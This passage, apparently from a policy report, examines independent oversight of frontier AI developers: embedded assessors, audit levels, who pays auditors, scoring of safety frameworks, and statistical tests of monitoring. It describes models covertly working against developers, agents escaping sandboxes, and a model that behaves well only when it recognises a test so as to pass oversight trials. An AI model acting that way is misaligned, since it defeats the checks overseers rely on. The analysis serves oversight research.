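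None of this shows that METR softened a conclusion, and since it disclosed the terms, readers can judge how far to trust the results. But a developer's right to approve publication makes an assessor independent partly in name only, because the developer decides which of the assessor's conclusions others hear. An assessor that published something damaging to the developer and kept its access would be better evidence of independence.

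An overseer can also be captured, gradually coming to serve the interests of those it oversees. An assessor who shares an office with a developer's engineers for two years may adopt their assumptions or hope for a job at the company. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating assessors, disclosing conflicts of interest and requiring a waiting period before an assessor can join a developer. The United States already makes certain senior bank examiners wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised.

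Rotating overseers loses knowledge of a developer's systems that took months to acquire, and banning everyone with ties to the industry would exclude much of the available talent. Charnock and colleagues therefore emphasise disclosing and managing conflicts of interest. They also recommend a legal safe harbour, in which the developer promises not to sue over good-faith work within the agreed scope.

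### Compelling a response in time

Overseers' powers range from a right to be heard to the authority to halt a training run. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that bank supervisors succeed partly because they can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and everyone knows what comes next. A bank has little reason to heed a warning if it knows no order will follow.

Their four-part test (an owner, a date, a number, and a stop that someone has used or tested) is useful because fluent prose can't satisfy it. They would rather read "we have not yet stopped anything" than a description of a process. They find the number of decisions that changed after a challenge most informative. The number of stops is harder to interpret, since frequent stops may mean that the overseer is vigilant or that the developer's earlier controls are poor.

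OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, a board committee, does fairly well on this test. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, quotes trial evidence from the committee's chair, Zico Kolter. He said that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This evidence identifies who is responsible, gives the number of formal requests, and describes delays that took place. It doesn't include dates or reasons, and since the committee "requested" the delays, it is unclear what would have happened if management had refused.

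An overseer's power to order a stop may also be ineffective, either because the contract lists triggers that never apply or because other people can override the decision. In *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board*, Yoshino and Lemos (2026) raise the concern about overrides in the case of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose appointees hold a majority on the company's board. The trust's governing agreement is not public, its trustees serve one-year terms, and shareholders keep little-understood powers to override it. They recommend irrevocable funding, fixed terms, published reasons, and removal only for cause.

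They have an interest in this form of oversight, since both belong to the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its decisions about what users may post. The board has made more than 200 decisions that Meta had to follow. That record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that an AI developer would obey a similar body, because a company loses far less by restoring a deleted post than by shelving an AI model.

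Adding up an overseer's deadlines shows whether it can act in time. Suppose an assessor must give a safety manager 10 days to respond, then the board 20 days, then an outside body 30. That takes 60 days, so if the release is 45 days away, the model will be out before the outside body rules. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a short emergency stop that only an independent body can extend, with a fast right of appeal. They also want developers to publish how long each model took to build and how long independent checking took, along with a rule fixed in advance for which checks must finish before the next step. They admit that no particular ratio between the two times is safe.

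An overseer can have too much power. A mistaken order to stop could delay a developer by months, and officials with wide discretion may not have to answer to anyone if they use it badly. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* acknowledges that supervisors sometimes work with limited accountability, and says they should have wide discretion only where the aim is important enough to justify that risk. An overseer that can order a developer to stop should therefore have to give written reasons whenever it uses that power, or considers using it and decides not to.

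### Auditors, embedded assessors and supervisors

| | Auditor | Embedded assessor | Supervisor with stop authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees | Evidence within an agreed scope | Systems, staff and records, much as an employee would | Whatever the law or contract lets it demand |
| Can do | Give or withhold a favourable opinion | Warn, escalate and, if the terms allow, publish | Order a halt to specified activities |
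| Timing | Usually at intervals | While work is under way | While work is under way |
| Main weakness | May arrive after the decision | Depends on others to act | Can make costly mistakes |

These roles overlap. A contract could give an embedded assessor the authority to stop work, and a supervisor could hire an auditor to examine a technical question. Rosenbacke and colleagues complained in October that no frontier developer had described who outside the company could stop anything. Three of them work on tools for the kind of decision review they recommend, so they might benefit if developers took their advice.

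An auditor may be enough for a stable activity with modest risks, but an annual audit of a training process that changes every week mostly describes systems that have already been replaced.

### Designing an embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues set out seven choices that a developer and its assessors must make.

| Choice | Options | Recommendation | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to examine | Monitoring of AI agents, limits on what agents can reach, alignment, or other areas | At least the first three | Requires very sensitive access |
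| How to gather information | Systems, staff or documents | All three, to check each against the others | May expose trade secrets |
| How long to stay | A fixed period, a flexible period or continuously | Continuously | Ties up scarce assessors |
| When to assess | When the developer agrees, on a schedule, after set events, or unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after incidents or major changes | Some events are visible only to the developer |
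| What terms to set | Access, security, independence and legal protection | Settle all four beforehand | Slow negotiations |
| What to publish | Nothing, a notice, a summary or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter | Could reveal weaknesses to attackers |
| Where to escalate | Nowhere, a senior employee, the board or a government body | A senior employee, then the board | The board may not act |

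A good result is weaker evidence if the developer chooses when assessors visit, because it may invite them when it expects good news. Unannounced visits are more likely to show normal conditions, but vetting and supervising visitors at short notice is expensive. Charnock and colleagues would accept scheduled reviews, plus extra ones after major changes, until continuous assessment is feasible.

They also discuss an exit clause, which would let a developer block publication of the findings as long as it disclosed that the assessment took place. Such a clause might persuade a reluctant developer to take part, but readers would learn little more than the dates of the visit, and some might mistake participation for a clean result. They instead recommend leaving the final text to the assessors and allowing only narrow redactions of sensitive information.

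Developers can reasonably object to embedded assessment because assessors may overhear valuable secrets and hosting them takes engineers away from other work. Supervised rooms, company laptops and limits on what leaves the building would reduce the risk to secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors could in some respects be a smaller risk than employees, who may be able to leave for a competitor immediately.

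The design mainly improves the first three steps of the chain. Charnock and colleagues expect a route to government to be difficult to agree on while assessments remain voluntary, so action still depends on the developer's managers and board. Rosenbacke and colleagues would add a contract clause letting the outsider stop certain actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents operate outside a sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them. They concede that the contract would be least binding in the most important cases, since a developer facing an expensive stop could withdraw or move the work elsewhere. A stop clause is still worth having, because breaking a published contract would be harder to explain than ignoring advice.

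### The January 2026 auditing proposal

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine whole companies, covering misuse, unintended behaviour, security and social effects such as addiction to AI. They propose four levels of assurance so that readers know how far to trust a result. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Length | Access | Estimated cost | What could escape |
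|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model and a few internal documents | $300,000–$600,000 | Any deliberate concealment |
| 2. Moderate | Months | Logs, safety documents and staff across the company | $1 million or more | Faults outside the sample, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Years | Full access to models and the right to examine any decision | Several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception |
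| 4. Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks and short-notice inspections | Several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion |

They recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At the first level, auditors largely accept the company's statements without checking them, so a report that they found no problem is much weaker evidence than it sounds. In January, the third level appeared very difficult to reach and the fourth infeasible.

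Under the proposal's other principles, auditors should choose their own methods, document them well enough for someone else to repeat the work, and state their level of confidence. Their conclusions should lapse when the facts behind them change, for instance when the developer retrains the model. If a developer refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count that against the developer. An oversight body would inspect the auditors' work and could remove their accreditation. It would be modelled on the body the United States created for financial auditors after the Enron scandal.

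The fees seem small compared with the possible harms. In another invented example, an audit costs $1 million and averts 0.1% of a $20 billion harm, or $20 million. Under the threshold rule, the audit is worthwhile if the chance of the harm exceeds 5%. Counting staff time would raise that threshold, as would any failure to act on the findings. Several co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would presumably get more business from wider auditing, but the proposal openly describes how much the lower levels would miss.

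### Who should choose and pay the assessor

In Gujarat, auditors reported much more honestly once factories stopped choosing and paying them. The Institute for Law and AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that leading proposals for AI would have developers choose and pay their auditors, as the factories did. Under these proposals, the government sets safety goals and licenses private verifiers, which compete to certify developers. Supporters such as Gillian Hadfield and Dean Ball argue that private bodies understand the technology better than a government agency would and can revise their standards faster.

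That is a good argument for using private experts, but developers don't have to be the ones who choose them. A verifier that competes for developers' business can win it by being better or by being more lenient. Licensing limits leniency only if the government is willing to withdraw licences.

Having developers pay their auditors has practical advantages. It can begin without a new law, and charities may not be able to fund all the work. Brundage and colleagues accept it at the lower assurance levels if the fee doesn't depend on the result, though they want the industry to move away from it quickly. Other industries commonly add a safeguard by limiting the share of an auditor's revenue that comes from one client to 10% or 15%. Such a limit is hard to apply in so small a market. An auditor whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least seven to stay under 15%, and only six companies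 signed the White House Accord.

Under a pooled fund, all developers would pay in and an independent body would pay the assessors, so no developer could use its fee to influence its assessor's verdict. The body should also assign the assessors, because an assessor still has a reason to please a developer that can replace it. Developers might jointly press the body for leniency, so it would need protected funding and directors whom the industry can't remove.

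Under state supervision, public money or a compulsory levy funds the overseer, and the law can give it power to act. But governments often struggle to match the industry's salaries, and regulators can be captured too. A government that wants its country's AI companies to win may pressure its own supervisors. Brundage and colleagues prefer a mixture in which private auditors do the work and a body with government authority checks its quality.

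The Institute for Law and AI prefers compulsory liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a danger loses its own money, so it has a reason to choose a competent assessor and believe bad news. Insurance should work best for moderate harms that happen often enough to price. But if a policy covers at most $1 billion of a $20 billion harm, the insurer bears only a twentieth of the loss and has too little reason to insist on expensive precautions. Insurers may also avoid the market. Brundage and colleagues mention that some have asked regulators about excluding AI risks from their policies.

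Brundage and colleagues recommend no particular payment model, because there is little evidence about which works. A pooled fund that also assigns assessors looks like the best first step, since it addresses the conflict of interest directly and doesn't depend on anyone pricing a catastrophe. A pilot starting in Connecticut may provide some evidence on verifiers that companies hire themselves. The state may approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates will help companies in court but not fully protect them.

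### Four current arrangements

| Arrangement | What outsiders examine | Who chooses them | What follows from a bad finding | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Internal controls, with no specified tests | Each company | A report to a board committee; no penalties | Voluntary; six companies signed in September |
| OpenAI's agreements | Agreed models, data, systems and questions | OpenAI | Published reports | Signed on 16 November |
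| Illinois SB 315 | Compliance with the law's own requirements | The developer | Depends on the state enforcing the law | Law; audits begin in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | How developers manage risks | Usually the developer, from licensed organisations | A report to federal overseers | Bill in the House of Representatives |

The Accord currently fails most of the checks because it leaves almost everything to the companies. It includes a date but no number, and it gives nobody outside a company the power to call a stop. It may still have had some effect. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI said its November agreements support its commitments under the Accord. But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already promised in mid-September to give independent evaluators employee-like access, so the agreements can't be due to the Accord alone.

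OpenAI has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will look for signs that models covertly work against their developer and assess whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training. The group is strong on the second check because each organization has relevant expertise.

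Access is more limited than Altman's promise suggested. Apollo can see code, training data and intermediate versions of models, but only for models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026). OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may speak to and can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons. OpenAI acknowledges that METR's work will be narrower than METR proposed, according to Mother Jones. METR does have room to decide what to investigate in the first of its two assessments.

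Apollo's publication terms, quoted by the AI blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are better than those of last summer's pilot. A team of six will work at OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions.

A more awkward clause lets Apollo publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer says that a monitor was switched off for a weekend, and no log survives. If OpenAI declines to confirm this, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined and explain how that limits the conclusions, but it can't report what the engineer said. The clause protects OpenAI from rumours, but it would also suppress true accounts of events that left no record.

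The fourth check is the weakest. Accounts of the agreements describe access and reports, but no power to halt a run or delay a release. OpenAI could strengthen the agreements by adding one sentence, such as: "If an assessor finds that a model has tried to disable its monitoring, OpenAI will suspend that model's internal use within 24 hours until the Safety and Security Committee gives written reasons for resuming." For now, outsiders must rely on the law to force OpenAI to act. ITPro reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A court can impose penalties, but usually long after the event.

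In Illinois, SB 315 makes the audit compulsory, so a developer can't avoid scrutiny by declining to sign a contract. Charnock and colleagues explain that the auditor checks each year whether a large developer is meeting the law's requirements. The law also requires each developer to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer could therefore describe a modest approach and pass its audit. The developer hires the auditor, so the conflict of interest remains, and a yearly audit may come too late to affect a particular training run.

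The FRONTIER Act would go further by sending the verifiers' findings to federal officials. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, sponsor the bill, and OpenAI supports it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). In late November, the article's questions for the next Congress still included who would license the auditors and who would pay them. If the current Congress doesn't pass the bill before early January, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

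Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, says that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". In a paper, she and her co-authors also warn of capture and of rules that protect large companies from competitors, so support from a leading developer is not by itself a reason to trust the bill. If the bill's sponsors reintroduce it, they could address her first concern by requiring developers to fix serious faults by a set date and naming the official who can halt the activity if they don't.

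## Scoring safety policies and laws from their text

Anyone can read the bill for the FRONTIER Act and check whether it names an official who can halt a dangerous activity. Scoring a law or a company policy means asking many such questions and turning the answers into numbers. Scoring can begin as soon as the text is public, long before the rule has any results.

Suppose a developer's safety framework says, "We may delay a release if testing raises serious concerns." Raters want to know whether the developer commits to holding back models that fail its tests. They have already defined four levels: 0 for no mention, 1 for a vague intention, 2 for a firm promise, and 3 for a firm promise that names the test and the person who decides. This sentence earns a 1, because "may" leaves the developer free not to delay and "serious concerns" is vague. The raters record the sentence beside the score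 so that others can check their reading.

They do the same for every other criterion, multiply each score by a weight for its importance, and add up the results. They should set the weights before they see any scores, so that nobody can adjust them to favour a particular company. They should also record the date and version of the document, because the score doesn't apply to later versions.

At least two people should score the text separately before they compare answers. A high rate of agreement can still mislead if most of the answers are the same. Suppose two raters each call 70% of clauses vague, and agree on 80% of clauses. Two people who gave those answers at random would agree 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

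(0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.52

The raters are therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

### SaferAI's scores for company frameworks

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the safety frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, a French non-profit, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups.

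Each criterion has a checklist, and the raters could award 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. For example, G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, earned 90% on external audit for promising an outside audit of its compliance every year. Meta earned 10% because it mentioned outside experts but promised no audit. SaferAI published its quotations, reasoning and suggested improvements for all 780 scores.

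| Group of criteria | Anthropic | OpenAI | Median of 12 companies | Best score on every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 26% | 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 21% | 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 41% | 38% | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 49% | 35% | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 34% | 33% | 18% | 54% |

G42 came third with 24%, followed by Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%. The benchmark is deliberately demanding, so a score of 18% doesn't mean that a company does 18% of what safety requires.

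The last column describes an imaginary company that copied the best-scoring wording on each criterion. Its score of 54% is good evidence that companies could promise more, since at least one of them already makes each of these promises. But the figure is probably a little too high, because one lenient mark can raise it, while a harsh mark usually makes no difference because another company's score is used instead. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score also belongs to a company outside the five leading developers. Such a company may promise freely because it doesn't expect to build a model dangerous enough that it would have to act on the promise.

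The study is most useful for showing what nearly all the companies leave out. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero on looking for kinds of risk that nobody has identified yet, and none scored above 10%. No company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6%.

Stelling and colleagues suggest that these gaps have different causes. Banks and airlines have had risk officers and internal auditors for decades, so an AI company without them has probably chosen not to copy an existing practice. But good methods for measuring and analysing AI risks may not exist yet.

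The scoring has two weaknesses. The first is that the raters didn't work separately. One researcher first scored three of the groups and another scored governance, then two colleagues reviewed every score and the team revised the scores until few disagreements remained. This should catch mistakes, but it doesn't show how far the raters would have agreed independently. The second weakness is that SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that came third. SaferAI disclosed this and published its reasoning, so sceptical readers can rescore G42 themselves.

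### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, takes a broader approach in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). It collected evidence on nine companies for 37 indicators in six areas. The evidence included safety frameworks, test results, lawsuits and news reports. Five of the companies also answered a survey.

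A panel of seven experts then graded the companies, each expert covering only the areas they knew well. The experts decided for themselves how much each indicator should count. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area grades.

| Company | Overall score (A+ = 4.3) | Overall grade | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
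| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the Hugging Face break-in or the pauses that followed.

The scorecard gives OpenAI a C, down from a C+ in the previous edition, but the text of the same report gives it a C+. A C+ starts at 2.3, which OpenAI missed by only 0.02. The C is probably correct, because the scorecard seems to round down. It gives Anthropic a C+ for a score of 2.66, which is much closer to the 2.7 needed for a B−.

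The institute keeps individual grades confidential, which may help reviewers be frank. But outsiders cannot measure how much the reviewers agreed, because three Cs have the same average as a B, a C and a D.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk, and that several panel members share its concerns. This matters most for the grades on existential safety (preparation for AI that could escape human control), where no company got more than a D+. A panel that thought such a disaster very unlikely might have graded more generously. The panel's opinions matter less for comparisons between companies, because the same reviewers graded them all.

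Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights. Publishing the weights lets Mistral's customers add the safety controls they need and lets outsiders examine the models. The complaint is fair for the indicator on preventing customers from retraining a model to remove its safeguards, because this is very hard to prevent once the weights are public. But Mistral could publish a safety framework and still publish its weights, and it hadn't published a framework.

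The index and SaferAI's study agree that Anthropic and OpenAI lead and that all the developers need to improve a lot. This agreement is weaker evidence than two independent assessments would provide, because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence when it graded safety frameworks. They disagree about whether Meta or Google DeepMind ranks higher. SaferAI puts Meta slightly ahead because it rewards explicit promises, and Meta was more specific about how disasters might happen. The institute puts Google DeepMind well ahead, partly because the institute also counts research and testing.

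### Scoring national laws

Laws are harder to compare than company policies, because one country may put into a statute what another puts into voluntary guidance. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) proposes scoring everything a government has adopted by a fixed date, including laws, strategies, official guidance and budgets. This stops a rater from judging a country by its most impressive document alone.

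The 25 criteria fall into five categories: safety, feasibility, scope, individual rights, and social and economic effects. Raters score smaller questions within each criterion from 1 (absent) to 5 (fully specified) and cite the relevant provision for each score.

Raters score a rule's legal force separately from its detail. If they looked only at the main AI documents, the EU and South Korea would get 5 for legal force because their AI acts are binding, and Singapore would get 2 because its framework is voluntary official guidance. Yet Singapore's guidance may describe a practice more clearly than a broadly worded statute, and would then deserve a higher score for clarity.

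The framework also distinguishes a missing rule from missing evidence. If raters search properly and find no rule, they give a 1. If they can't tell, perhaps because no reliable translation exists, they mark the question "not scorable" and leave it out of the average. For example, if a country scores 4 on two of a criterion's three questions and the third is not scorable, its average is 4. Treating the unclear rule as absent would lower the average to 3. The Future of Life Institute's panel could have used this option. Some of its reviewers found "not much to evaluate" in how DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral treat whistleblowers, while others noted that there were no reported cases of whistleblowing or retaliation.

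Raters must work independently and calculate their agreement before they discuss differences. They must also publish the share of questions they could score.

Prabhakar and colleagues state that a score measures readiness on paper and does not estimate enforcement or results. They have not yet scored any country in full, so they still have to show that different raters using their framework would reach similar answers.

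### How weights change the ranking

Suppose, in an invented example, that two policies have these scores:

| | Governance | Risk analysis | Equal weights | 30% governance, 70% risk analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 70 | 20 | 45 | 35 |
| Policy B | 40 | 45 | 42.5 | 43.5 |

Policy A scores higher with equal weights, but policy B scores higher if risk analysis counts for 70%. The order changes when governance has a weight of about 45%. Someone might prefer A if they think a well-run company will eventually improve its risk analysis, or B if they think good managers can't control a danger they haven't measured.

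The top of SaferAI's ranking also depends on the weights. Anthropic leads OpenAI by one percentage point because of its governance score. If governance counted for less than about 19% of the total instead of 25%, and the other three groups shared the rest equally, OpenAI would lead. Readers can therefore more safely conclude that the two companies are roughly level than that Anthropic has the best framework.

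Weighting categories equally is also a choice, and it can give individual criteria different weights. Prabhakar and colleagues give each category 20% of the total, but the rights category has four criteria and the feasibility category has six. Privacy, a rights criterion, therefore counts for 5% of the total, while enforceability, a feasibility criterion, counts for 3.3%. They present equal weighting as a transparent starting point and ask anyone who uses other weights to report the results under both sets of weights.

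A policy might also get a high total score despite failing on a critical criterion, such as the power to stop a dangerous release, if it scores very well on everything else. Raters could set a minimum score for each critical criterion that a policy must meet regardless of its total.

### Promises that became weaker

Comparing two versions of the same document is probably the best use of scoring, because a small change of wording can turn a promise into an option. SaferAI recorded several such changes at xAI and Google DeepMind in 2025:

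| Company | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside teams would test its safeguards | xAI "may" give outside teams unredacted versions of its publications |
| xAI | A promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" | "We may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, with doubling the 2020–2024 pace as an example | The same threshold, without the figure |
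| Google DeepMind | Three named councils with responsibility for decisions | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Google DeepMind | No mention of competitors' risks | Permission to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models |

Neither company clearly explained these changes. xAI had also included capability thresholds in a draft framework. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the model's hacking abilities exceeded the draft's thresholds. The final framework, published in August, omitted the thresholds. xAI may have decided that they were badly chosen, but without an explanation, outsiders can't rule out that it removed them because they had become inconvenient.

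Anthropic made a bigger change but explained it. Its original policy committed it to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if other developers didn't. It argued that catastrophic risk depends on what every frontier developer does, so a company that paused alone would fall behind while the others continued.

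A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute wrote that this retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board". The index also found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened their own commitments to pause. Anthropic can't be responsible for all of this, since Google DeepMind had already loosened its framework. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* claims that the company's first policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones. If so, dropping one of its promises might also affect what competitors do.

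Frequent revisions also make scores outdated. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists five versions between September 2023 and February 2026, about one every seven months. SaferAI scored version 2.2, so its 34% doesn't describe the version that replaced it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which covers 12 companies' policies, also lists version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy. Comparing version numbers shows whether either source covers the current policy. By July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, five leading companies had published or updated fuller frameworks, and SaferAI had updated its ratings.

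The scoring schemes also change. SaferAI's first ratings, described in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, graded companies out of 5 and covered all their public documents. The edition reported in Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (July 2025) used 65 criteria and percentages. A company's result could differ between editions even if its policy stayed the same.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, produced by researchers at Stanford and other universities, has a similar problem. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that companies' average score fell from 58 to 40 out of 100 between 2024 and 2025. But the researchers had added new indicators and companies. To find out how much companies had changed, someone would have to score the same companies' older disclosures against the new indicators.

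### Flexible wording

Developers can reasonably defend words such as "may" and "as appropriate". They are writing rules for models that don't exist yet, and nobody knows which safeguards will work. A company that commits to a particular safeguard might have to keep using it after finding a better one. Stelling and colleagues also note the argument that rigid commitments can distort risk assessments. Staff have a reason to avoid a finding that would automatically stop a valuable project.

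Critics reply that a company can't break a promise that lets it do whatever it likes. Flexibility that depends on competitors is particularly worrying because if each company may relax its safeguards whenever another does, one careless company can lower the standard for all of them.

The defence is stronger for some clauses than for others. Nobody has a proven way to control a model that resists control, so a company that promises only to research the problem may be honest. Scientific uncertainty explains much less well why Google DeepMind stopped naming the councils that make its decisions, or why xAI no longer promises to notify law enforcement immediately. The companies could have legal or practical reasons for those changes, but they should state them.

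A developer can leave its choice of safeguards open while committing to how it will decide whether to release a model. A hypothetical policy might say, "We will choose safeguards after testing the model. We will not release it until the safety committee has approved them in writing, and we will publish its reasons within 30 days." The company could change its technical approach, but an outsider could still check whether the committee approved the safeguards before release and whether the company published the reasons on time.

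### What a good score can't show

A good score doesn't show that a company keeps its promises. xAI had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card, where developers usually report them. A company can also behave better than its policy requires. After Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause, it paused some of its riskier training and postponed the pretraining of its next frontier model.

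A good score also doesn't show that the promised measures would work. SaferAI gives credit for a capability threshold even if the company has set it too high to catch a dangerous model, and for an external audit even if the auditor lacks independence. Anthropic and OpenAI had the two highest scores, and both later disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. This is a good reason not to treat the ranking as a ranking of safety. It doesn't prove that their frameworks are useless, because both companies also have some of the most capable models and may look harder for incidents. Measuring how models behave requires other evidence, such as the tests that iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes.

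The same caution applies to laws. Mistral's last place is very weak evidence against EU law, though the Future of Life Institute finds it striking given the EU's lead in AI regulation. The Commission could not enforce its rules for general-purpose models until August, two months after the institute stopped collecting evidence, and those rules also apply to American companies that sell in Europe.

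Scoring can also change what companies write. SaferAI suggests improvements for every criterion, which helps companies that want to do better, but a company could also raise its score by adding the suggested sentences and changing nothing else. For example, it might appoint a chief risk officer who has no staff and never attends the meetings where managers decide on releases. Raters could make this harder by giving full marks only to companies that also publish evidence of using the measure, such as a decision the officer changed.

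SB 53 gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, even though precise promises earn better scores. Under the law, California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note, and a precise promise is easier to break than a vague one. Legislators could reduce this conflict by requiring every framework to contain certain precise commitments, so that a company gains nothing by leaving them out.

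Some scores may also penalise candour. G42 received 90% for its annual audits of compliance with its framework. Anthropic received 75% for roughly annual reviews, partly because it stated that the reviews would check procedures and not results. G42's promise was firmer in other ways, which may justify the gap, but its audits might have the same limit. If companies lose points for honest caveats, they may stop writing them. Raters could avoid this by asking every company the same question about what its audits cover and giving no credit for anything left unclear.

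## Testing whether oversight works in practice

A safety framework can promise that staff will notice a rogue agent within 30 minutes, but nobody can tell from the text whether they would. Four sources of evidence can help before a disaster settles the matter:

- In an exercise, an overseer stages an emergency, such as an agent breaking out of its test environment. It watches whether the alarm sounds, whether anyone understands it and whether the run stops.
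- Testers plant a fault by inserting a weakness or an example of bad behaviour without telling the people who are supposed to find it.
- Near misses, such as the break-in at Hugging Face, show how safeguards failed when nobody had staged the emergency.
- Records of challenges list the decisions that people objected to and whether managers changed them.

An overseer can repeat exercises and plant faults as often as its resources allow, but these tests only cover dangers that somebody has imagined. Near misses include some that nobody imagined, but they are rare and happen at random. Records of challenges help show whether objections have any effect.

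### Finding 17 of 20 planted faults

In an invented example, an assessor hides 20 faults in the logs of a developer's AI agents, and the monitoring team finds 17 of them. That is a detection rate of 85%, but with so small a sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 62% to 97%. If the team's true rate were at either end of that range, a result at least this far from it in the same direction would occur only about 2.5% of the time. The team might be missing anywhere from one fault in 30 to more than one in three. Finding 170 of 200 would narrow the interval to about 79% to 90%.

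Even a precise detection rate applies only to faults like the planted ones. If 12 of the 20 planted faults were easy and the team found all of them, but found only five of the eight hard ones, its detection rate for hard faults would be about 63%, with an interval of 24% to 91%. Real problems may be even harder to find, because testers can only plant faults they know how to make.

The team could also find all 20 faults by flagging everything, so the assessor has to count false alarms too. If the team knows a test is under way, it will probably look harder than usual. The assessor can reduce this effect by planting faults at random times over several months. The assessor can also leave some faults in place after the team has found them, to see whether anyone escalates the problem and stops the run.

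### No failures in 60 trials

Suppose an assessor stages 60 break-out attempts and the safeguards stop every one. If the safeguards fail with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)^60. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 4.9%, so after 60 clean trials the failure rate could still be near 5%. Dividing three by the number of clean trials gives approximately this limit. Lowering it to 1% takes about 300 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

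Even a 0.1% failure rate can be too high when many agents run at once. If 1,200 agents each have an independent 0.1% chance of escaping, there is about a 70% chance that at least one escapes. If that agent can tell the others how it escaped, the remaining failures won't be independent.

Trials often aren't independent. If an assessor runs six scenarios ten times each, and each scenario always ends the same way, the sixty runs count as only six trials, and the safeguards could be failing in as many as 39% of scenarios. This estimate also assumes that the model and its safeguards stay the same, so retraining the model weakens the evidence from earlier trials.

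### When a model behaves differently under test

Some models can tell a test from real use, which undermines both calculations. In another invented example, a model breaks a rule 10% of the time in real use but never when it recognises a test. It recognises 90% of tests, so it fails only 1% of them. The chance that it passes 60 in a row is about 55%, even though its real failure rate is twice the 5% limit that 60 clean trials seem to establish.

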